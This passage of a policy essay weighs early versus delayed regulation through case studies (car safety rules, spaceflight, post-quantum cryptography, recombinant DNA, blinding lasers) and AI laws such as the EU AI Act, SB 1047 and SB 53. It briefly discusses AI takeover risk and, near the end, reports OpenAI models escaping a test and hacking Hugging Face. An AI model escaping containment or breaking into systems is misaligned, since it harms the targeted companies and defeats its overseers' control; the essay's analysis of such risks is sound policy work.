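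But the model assumes that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. That was not true of airbags, because General Motors' small fleet of airbag cars in the 1970s had too few crashes to show how often airbags would kill children. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, but leave that possibility for later work. The model also treats the absence of bad news as good news, which is reasonable only if somebody is looking for harm, and for decades hardly anyone studied how cars injured people.

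In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026), people learn both by using more of a technology, which is risky because they can't undo it, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The company knows more than the regulator but cares less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology may grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap does no damage, since it may have seen a warning sign that the regulator has not.

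Zoox's exemption, which is limited to 2,500 driverless cars, already works somewhat like this. It is hard to set a cap low enough to limit the damage but high enough to learn much about how safe the cars are. If 2,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. One or two people die on American roads for every 125 million miles driven, so it would take many years to tell from deaths alone whether the cars were safer than human drivers. It would take less time to tell from injuries. The House bill that would have raised the limit in stages was closer to a speed limit, but a proper speed limit would have tied each increase to the safety record.

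### Learning from accidents

Ball and Tegmark disagree about how far people can rely on experience. In Shapira's debate, Ball described the sequence he considers normal in America. People build and use a technology. When it causes demonstrated harm, courts deal with the first cases through liability. Companies and others gradually agree on standards, and governments eventually write those standards into law. He expected this to take a decade or more for general AI models. In his view, standards that officials write before anyone has experience with the technology tend to be "unrealistic and burdensome".

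The car followed this sequence only in part, because courts did little about crash injuries until 1968, when federal standards were already taking effect. Relying on liability has side effects too, since fear of lawsuits can discourage inventors just as fear of regulation can. The economist Gans (2024) cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

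Tegmark accepted Ball's history. People invented fire long before fire codes, and cars long before seat belt laws, and he thinks learning from mistakes was the right approach to both. He would still use it for most AI, including self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he argues that as technology gets more powerful, the worst possible accident gets worse, until a single accident would do more harm than any lesson from it could justify. He thinks nuclear weapons are past that point, which is why nobody proposes selling hydrogen bombs and learning from the accidents, and he thinks superintelligence is even further past it.

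Ball would not wait for an accident before writing rules against some of the largest disasters. For biological weapons, he favours controls on physical steps, such as making companies that produce synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This rule has a good chance of still working as AI changes, because a terrorist would need the DNA whatever kind of AI had helped to design it. Ball wants early rules where someone can describe the danger precisely, and he doesn't think anyone has done that for human extinction.

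They also gave very different probabilities. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies go ahead without anything like the Food and Drug Administration for AI. The two outcomes are not quite the same, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000. With a gap that large, two people could agree on every other number in the model and still reach opposite conclusions.

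Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. That is a good reply, because the reason to test a product in advance is that its maker may not know what it does. Ball made a better point about forecasts, which was that people who imagine future risks tend to overstate them because they picture the technology changing while society stays the same. He thought that anyone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering. But society had time to adapt to those tools, and Ball and Tegmark disagree about whether it would have time to adapt to superintelligence.

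Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would leave that work to one approved group, and he considers such a monopoly dangerous in itself. *K* would not include this possible harm from an early rule, because the harm could outlast the rule.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball defended the decision to wait on SB 1047, the California bill he had opposed. A year later, he said, there had been no catastrophe that the bill would have prevented, so "we didn't lose that much". This is true of that year, but one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a later year with more capable systems. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that making rules early also lets officials see how they work and improve them each year, much as a software company improves a product. He conceded that governments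 are not very good at this and often leave a rule alone once they have made it.

### Making a rule easier to replace

Legislators have several ways to lower *K*. None of them needs a forecast of how the technology will develop.

| Tool | How it works | An example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses on a set day unless somebody renews it | A law that ends after eight years | Renewal becomes a habit |
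| Scheduled review | An agency must re-examine the rule by a set date and report | The reports on spaceflight that the aviation regulator sends to Congress | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Trigger | The rule changes when a measurable event happens | Dole's airbag rule, which would have lapsed if enough states had passed belt laws | Companies work on the trigger instead of the danger |
| Temporary exemption | A company may depart from the rule on a small scale to test a different design | The exemption for Zoox's driverless cars | The agency decides too slowly, or the scale is too small |

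The failures are not always bad, since carmakers who worked on Dole's trigger helped to bring about the belt laws.

A rule that is easy to change can discourage investment, because a company has little reason to spend money on meeting a requirement that may be gone in three years. Airbag suppliers had this problem because the deadline kept moving. If a rule is meant to force a new technology into existence, manufacturers have to believe that the rule will last. A rule that only spreads existing practice can be much more provisional.

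Making rules easy to change also helps whoever has a majority at the time. Mashaw and Harfst describe how NHTSA gave up on a rollover standard in 1994 and decided to publish figures on how easily each model tips over. Congress barred it from spending money on this until the National Academy of Sciences had studied the matter. In 2000 Congress ordered the agency to develop a rollover test and publish the results.

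One way to get some of both is to keep the required result fixed and let the agency revise the details. NHTSA is doing this with the brake standard and its pedal clause. Some AI laws similarly let officials revise the thresholds that determine which models are covered.

### The learning period for spaceflight

In 2004 Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from making rules for the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Congress wanted to let a new industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens. People in the industry call this period the learning period.

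Despite the ban, the FAA still licenses launches and protects people on the ground. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that operators must train their crews and be able to put out a cabin fire, because a crew that loses control could endanger the public. The law also lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a death or serious injury. Passengers fly under informed consent, which means the company must tell them about the risks and disclose that the government has not certified the craft.

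This was a good candidate for waiting, and the fifth premise should hold here if it holds anywhere. The designs were very different, with some companies developing capsules on top of rockets and another a winged craft that drops from a carrier aeroplane. The passengers would be few, and they would be volunteers who knew the flight was dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) reports that no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight by May 2025. One crew member died in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight. Investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early and that the designers had not guarded against the risk that a single human error could destroy the craft. A rule requiring designers to guard against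 that risk would have applied to both capsules and winged craft.

The learning went less well. No commercial American craft took anyone to space between October 2004 and December 2018, so there was almost nothing to study when the original eight years ended in 2012. GAO counted 38 commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023, 32 of them from 2021 to 2023. That is still so few that, even if one operation in thirteen killed somebody, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 38 in a row without a death.

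Congress extended the ban to 2015, then to 2023, and then several more times for short periods. In April 2023 the FAA set up a committee with the industry to recommend what the first rules should be. That September it told Congress that it believed "both the industry and the agency are ready" for a new safety framework (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Major industry groups disagreed that it was time for one (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development, a campaign group, asks for at least eight more years and for passengers to keep flying under informed consent indefinitely. Congress moved the end of the ban to 1 January 2028 in an annual defence bill, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* still gives that date.

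By then a pause meant to last eight years will have lasted 23. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to publish a final rule once it was allowed to start. If that is still right, the first rule will arrive around 2033, although the committee's work may shorten the wait. If passengers died in a capsule accident in 2027, the agency could act against whatever caused it but would have no general standard ready.

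The expiry date made Congress revisit the question repeatedly, but not decide it on the evidence, because adding a line to a large bill was always easier than settling the argument. The law also ended the learning period on a set date, though what mattered was how much anyone had learned. Congress could have ended it after a certain number of flights, or required companies to report every close call in the meantime. Either would have suited an industry whose first passengers flew more than a decade later than expected.

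### Requiring what carmakers already fit

NHTSA's later rules show a less obvious kind of waiting. Mashaw and Harfst examined the eight major safety rules the agency adopted between 2003 and 2013. Each mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting, had promised to fit, or could easily add. Seven carried out direct orders from Congress.

The clearest case is electronic stability control, an anti-skid system that carmakers had been selling since the mid-1990s. NHTSA proposed requiring it in September 2006 and finished the rule only seven months later. The agency took its definition from an engineering society's report and based the test on systems already on the road, 98 per cent of which passed. The average cost was $58 a vehicle, and nobody had much reason to sue.

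By the standards of the small model, this was an excellent rule, because it was almost certain to fit and there was hardly anything to replace. But there was little harm left for it to prevent. About 29 per cent of 2006 models had stability control, and carmakers already planned to raise that to 71 per cent by the 2011 model year. The rule required 95 per cent in 2011 and all new light vehicles after that.

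NHTSA estimated that stability control in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of those, for raising the share of new light vehicles with the system from 71 to 100 per cent. To claim that number every year, the agency had to assume that the share would have stayed at 71 per cent permanently without the rule. Mashaw and Harfst extend the earlier trend and think every new vehicle would have had the system by some time between 2012 and 2015 even without the rule.

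If they are right, the rule made a difference to 2011 models and perhaps to a shrinking share of the next three years' models. On NHTSA's figures, it would have saved roughly 1,300 to 5,900 lives over the time those vehicles were on the road. An earlier rule could have saved more. 71 per cent of 2006-model vehicles lacked the system, and fitting it to all of them would have saved about 3,800 to 6,800 lives from that one model year.

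NHTSA could not have required stability control with the same confidence in the 1990s. The evidence that it prevents deaths came from early systems on expensive cars, and much of it appeared only around 2003 and 2004. NHTSA could plausibly have issued the rule two years earlier, but doing so ten years earlier would have been a gamble. Carmakers also needed time to build enough systems for every model.

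Some buyers waited longer than others. Mashaw and Harfst point out that safety equipment tends to appear first in luxury cars and spread slowly to cheaper ones. In 2000, buyers of expensive cars could get stability control, while buyers of small, cheap cars often had to wait until the law required it.

NHTSA has not always followed this approach since. In 2024 it required automatic emergency braking that avoids a collision at up to 62 miles an hour, which few cars then on sale could do. It gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association sued in January 2025.

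## Protections specified before the danger existed

Carmakers had been selling stability control for more than ten years before NHTSA required it. In a few other cases, people decided what protections to require before the dangerous technology existed or had hurt many people. The best examples are encryption that resists quantum computers, the containment of genetically altered microbes, and the ban on blinding laser weapons.

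### What a quantum computer would break

Browsers, banks and governments depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and lets anyone check a digital signature. Its security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the main systems, anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from a 600-digit product on an ordinary computer.

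In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, found a way to factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that would calculate with the quantum states of particles or circuits. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

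If the powers of *a* repeat with an even period *r*, then *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with the number being factored. An ordinary computer can't find the period for a 600-digit number because the pattern is far too long. A quantum computer could work on all the powers together and make the wrong answers cancel out. The number of steps would grow only polynomially with the number of digits. A similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects most public-key systems that don't use factoring.

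Nobody had a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm. In Physics Today's *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*, Shor recalls that for the first few years "everybody was completely convinced that it was not doable". A group at IBM first demonstrated the algorithm in 2001, using seven quantum bits to factor 15, according to History of Information's *Formulation of Shor's Algorithm for Quantum Computers*. But cryptographers already knew what a large quantum computer would do, whether it was built from trapped ions, superconducting circuits or light.

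Dean Ball, who is sceptical of early AI rules, makes an exception for the threat that quantum computers pose to cryptography. He told 80,000 Hours that democratic government is meant to be reactive, but that there is "basically mathematical certainty" about this threat, which makes it a well-defined problem to solve. He overstated the threat when he said that quantum computers would break all existing cryptography. They would only weaken ciphers such as AES, in which both sides already share a key, and longer keys make up for that.

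### Choosing replacements in public

The threat also starts before a capable quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and a capable quantum computer is *z* years away, the data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*. A hospital that needs 20 years of secrecy and 8 years to switch is already late if the computer is 15 years away.

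The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2015 and asked for submissions the following year. It assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and invited cryptographers worldwide to attack them, rather than designing one itself. Some failed badly, including SIKE, which NIST had kept as a possible backup. Shortly afterward, in 2022, researchers broke it in about an hour on a single computer.

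In August 2024, NIST issued three standards, one for general encryption and two for digital signatures (NIST, 2024). The encryption standard and the main signature standard depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker would have to find something like the shortest route between points in the grid, and nobody knows a fast way to do that, even on a quantum computer. The other signature standard uses different mathematics and serves as a backup in case somebody finds a fast way. In 2025, NIST chose a backup for general encryption that doesn't use lattices.

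These are very strict design standards. Each one prescribes an exact algorithm, because two computers can't communicate unless they use the same one. A performance standard would not have worked anyway, since no laboratory test can show that a code will resist every future attack. The closest substitute for such a test was to let experts spend years trying to break the code.

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography will be around for some time. NIST's plan for retiring them, published in October 2026, deprecates them after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier dates for the most important federal systems: the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. It makes sense to put key agreement first, because an attacker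 can store a stolen message and decrypt it later, whereas a forger has to break a signature while people still rely on it.

That schedule may be too slow, even though the warning came in 1994. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, cites warnings from companies such as Microsoft that a machine able to break public-key cryptography could appear within five years. Governments had a clear mathematical description of the danger but did not know when it would arrive, and they did little about it for two decades.

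### The attack on HAWK

Ball's "mathematical certainty" applies only to the threat. The defence relies on new problems that good mathematicians have failed to solve, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The case of one candidate in 2026 showed how much that difference matters.

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an addition to its first standards. It was fast, its signatures were small at 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic. On 14 May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round with eight others and encouraged more study of the assumptions behind its security.

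The first serious scare about HAWK was a mistake. In June four cryptographers published an attack that would have broken it completely if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days turning the attack into working code with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). The attack guesses repeatedly until it succeeds, so it is fast only if the number of guesses grows slowly with the size of the problem. But when Saarinen doubled the size of a very small version, a quantity that governs the number of guesses grew about 360-fold, which showed that one of the assumptions was wrong.

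The attack that worked came from Anthropic on 28 July. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could roughly halve its security in bits. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped it manage the project.

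For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering larger keys remained infeasible. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

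Léo Ducas, one of the designers, thinks the attack showed that this design was less secure than hoped, not that the underlying mathematics had failed. Comparing the design with the methods already standardized, he says, "We went one step too far," in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). According to the article, a human reached similar results later the same week.

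Nobody was using HAWK yet, so its failure harmed no users. The same discovery would have been an emergency if NIST had picked one promising scheme in 2022 and told everyone to install it. Eight candidates from four mathematical families remain, and none is based on lattices, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

AI could still find an attack on a cryptographic scheme that people use. The cryptographer's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of mathematical problems, and that too few people have studied them to be sure no good attacks remain. The post argues that this is the best possible time for AI to get good at finding attacks, because the world is in the middle of choosing replacements. That is true as long as the attacks are found before most systems have switched.

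NIST therefore promotes what it calls crypto agility, the ability to replace algorithms in working systems without losing security or interrupting operations. It also allows particularly sensitive systems to use an old method and a new one together, which takes more computing power but means a spy would have to break both. Neither precaution helps with messages that somebody recorded years earlier if a later attack breaks every method that protected them.

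### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a much vaguer danger in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in rodents and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

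In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required it.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments with genetically altered microbes. They couldn't estimate the chance that one of these microbes would make anyone ill, because nobody had seen it happen. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each type of experiment, and that scientists should still put off the most dangerous experiments.

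The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. They also graded the bacteria, starting with EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that already survived poorly in the gut. An EK2 strain had to be weakened so that no more than one in 100 million cells could keep the inserted DNA alive outside laboratory conditions. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm that limit.

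A researcher could trade one kind of protection for the other. Cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred the first EK2 strain, which needed nutrients it could not get in the gut and was easily killed by bile.

The survival limit was a performance standard that a laboratory could check without knowing what the inserted gene did. But a litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so a survival rate of one in 100 million would still leave 10,000 alive if somebody poured it down the sink. The guidelines therefore needed the physical barriers as well.

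### How the guidelines loosened

The evidence soon suggested that the risk was small. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, working in a maximum-containment laboratory. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The viral DNA proved far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH eased its guidelines in 1979 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

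It could do this quickly because the guidelines were conditions attached to research grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have put similar controls into law, but passed none. As grant conditions, the guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

The rules made some research harder while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the work needed P4 containment. Genentech, a new California company, helped to get around this requirement by using a gene that chemists had built from scratch. The guidelines treated such genes more leniently, and Genentech's method produced human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole effort as a mistake.

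Watson's judgement relies on knowledge that nobody had in 1974. A seven-month pause before Asilomar and a few years of strict containment were a small sacrifice for gaining that knowledge, and researchers did the experiments that justified looser rules while the strict ones were in force. This is close to the gradual loosening that is optimal in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Other critics think Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. The organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote histories of the controversy, argued that scientists had turned a question about who should control a powerful technology into one about laboratory safety, on which they were the experts.

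The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. But no guideline on laboratory containment could have stopped that programme, and the participants would probably not have agreed on anything in three and a half days if they had tried to settle every use of the technology. They could answer the narrower question of containment, but it was a mistake to treat that answer as settling the larger question of how the technology would be used.

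### Blinding lasers

A laser can blind people at long range because the eye's lens focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina. If a beam fills a pupil 7 millimetres wide and the eye focuses it to a spot 0.02 millimetres across, the light becomes (7/0.02)², or about 120,000, times as concentrated. A beam too weak to burn skin can therefore destroy the part of the retina that a person uses to read or recognize faces.

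Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of banning blinding laser weapons in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together experts on lasers, eye injuries and law. By 1995 the weapons were close to widespread use. A Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was developing another until the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn. In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined.

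The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye. It doesn't mention a laser's wavelength, power or type. It defines blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an eye chart to read what most people can read from 200 feet.

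The protocol defines the banned weapons by their effect, so the ban doesn't depend on the technology, but the words "specifically designed" make it depend on the maker's purpose. Armies may still use lasers to aim weapons, measure distances or disable cameras, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. They may also use dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only temporarily but can do lasting damage at close range. The protocol doesn't forbid developing or owning a blinding laser, and it provides for no inspections.

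No army is known to have blinded soldiers on a large scale since then. The protocol probably helped, because it gave armies a reason to drop programmes they had already started. But armies never needed blinding lasers to win battles, and every army had reason to fear that its own soldiers would be blinded. A similar ban on a weapon that generals badly wanted would have been much harder to get.

### What made early rules possible

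The three cases have several conditions in common, though none of them meets every condition in full.

| Condition | Quantum-resistant cryptography | Recombinant DNA | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can define the danger without knowing the device's final form | Yes: any machine that can run Shor's algorithm at scale | Partly: they could define an escape, but not the harm it would do | Yes: permanent blindness |
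| A test or barrier works whatever form the device takes | Partly: experts can attack a code, but can't prove it safe | Yes: sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Partly: a measure of blindness, but no inspections |
| Somebody can revise the rule | Yes, but not for messages already recorded | Yes: the NIH could change its own guidelines | Weakly: amendments need agreement between countries |
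| Somebody can enforce it | Yes for federal agencies, less so elsewhere | Yes for researchers with NIH grants, but not for companies | No, apart from pressure from other countries |

The cryptography case has the clearest danger, but it is also the least like regulating a new technology. NIST changed the cryptography that a quantum computer could break, rather than setting rules for building the computer safely, and software engineers had been implementing cryptography for decades. Early rules are easier to write when the protection can go into something familiar, as with the DNA screening that Ball favours.

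Ball told 80,000 Hours that biosecurity and cybersecurity resemble the quantum case, although the range of possible threats is wider. He doesn't think governing AI systems as a whole does. Proposals to ban superintelligence contain nothing as exact as Shor's algorithm or a line on an eye chart.

Asilomar is the more useful precedent for a danger like that, because the biologists could not define the harm either. They relied instead on measuring whether a microbe survived outside the laboratory. The same approach to AI would need a barrier that engineers could test without understanding everything the system might do. The barrier would also have to be stronger than the one Curtiss built, because a capable AI system, unlike a weakened bacterium, might plan its escape.

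## AI laws written ahead of the systems they cover

The European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill about models larger than any then known. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it. All of these lawmakers acted before the technology had settled, and enough has happened since to show which parts of the two older measures fitted it.

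### The EU AI Act

The Commission's draft grouped AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. It classed others, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, as high-risk. For chatbots, it required little more than that people know they were talking to a machine. Rules like these don't depend on which design becomes standard, because a tool that rejects job applicants can treat them unfairly whether it is a simple formula or a neural network.

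But the draft assumed that a system has an intended purpose. A large language model can write a poem, sort job applications and debug software, so its developer could truthfully say it wasn't built for any high-risk use. The Council, which represents the member states, had added general-purpose AI to its version of the law before ChatGPT came out, so officials had already seen the gap. After the launch, general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed parts of the negotiations. The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

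That chapter relies mostly on process standards. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, work to reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

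A limit like this is called a compute threshold, and it determines which models a rule covers by the number of operations used to train them. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. The six is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The European threshold is about 32 times that.

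Operations are a poor measure of danger, but a developer can count them before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Act's drafters expected the threshold to go out of date. The Commission can change it, or add other measures, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also name a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because it has very many users, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not one. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10^25, in 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

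The high-risk rules have had more trouble. They require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which is about as vague for developers as "sound" was for boiler inspectors in 1838. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the others are still under development.

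In mid-2026 the EU amended its AI Act, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products already covered by other safety laws, such as machinery, will follow in August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed. As of December 2026, the Act's bans and its chapter on general-purpose AI are in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since August.

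The chapter that lawmakers added late took effect first, while the rules at the centre of the 2021 draft have yet to take effect. The difficulty was deciding how to measure whether software that sorts job applications is good enough. The same kind of problem delayed the airbag rule in 1972, when a court found the crash dummy too loosely specified. Unsettled design explains little of the delay to the AI rules, since people were using such software before 2021. The one finished standard avoids the measurement problem because it covers quality management inside companies and doesn't require anyone to say how accurate a hiring tool must be.

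*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real. It argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time". Postponing the requirements was still better than making companies meet them before anyone had spelled them out. But if the remaining standards are not ready by late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

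### SB 1047 and the falling price of computing

California's Senate Bill 1047, or SB 1047, covered only the largest AI models, those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year.

At first the two conditions covered much the same models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains how the falling cost of computing would have undermined the bill. It cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029.

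That is a fall of about 28 per cent a year. At that rate, the price would have dropped below $100 million in about sixteen months, and the law would no longer have covered a model of exactly the size the legislators had in mind. By 2029 a developer could have used 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit, and still paid less than $100 million. The real fall may have been faster. In early 2025 Anthropic apparently trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, though that figure is second-hand.

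State officials could not have fixed this. From 2027, the bill would have let an agency change the threshold for the number of operations but not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so the agency could not have extended the bill to models that cost less.

An earlier version of the bill had a better safeguard, which also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024, under pressure from technology companies.

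The bill would always have covered some models, because developers also kept spending more on their largest ones. But it would have ended up covering expensive models, which were not necessarily the dangerous ones its supporters wanted to regulate. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason when he vetoed it in September 2024, writing that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

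### What California did with the extra year

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The results were published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended that companies disclose more about how they test their models and that the state collect reports of harm. It also argued that evidence for a policy can include simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already happened.

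Bommasani and colleagues share Ball's worry about path dependence but draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. Ball fears that an early rule will lock in the wrong arrangement. They point out that early technical choices also get locked in, as they did on the internet, so a government that stays out of those choices still helps decide the outcome.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the study to expand a narrower bill. He announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025, and Newsom signed the result, SB 53, that September. The state spent much of the twelve months between the veto and the new law on research, which made the delay more useful than most in the history of the car.

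SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million cost threshold. Its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a test that doesn't depend on the price of computing. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report risks. It doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

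GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the problem that SB 53 addresses as an "evidence dilemma", which is much the same as Collingridge's dilemma. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies decide how to manage their risks but must disclose how they do it, and later laws can build on those disclosures.

Ball came to support SB 53 partly because of the reasoning model o1-preview, but the bill had also changed. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a large company, and a disclosure rule that turns out to be useless is easy to replace, so someone who still expected the risks to be distant could have made the same switch.

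Reasoning models also exposed a weakness in compute thresholds. They work through a problem in many steps before answering, so a developer can improve results by using more computing on each question after training has finished. Those operations did not count toward the threshold in either Californian bill.

In the first big incident after SB 53 passed, OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack and that Wiener calls this a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, which a computer break-in seldom does. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, so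 it might have required a report.

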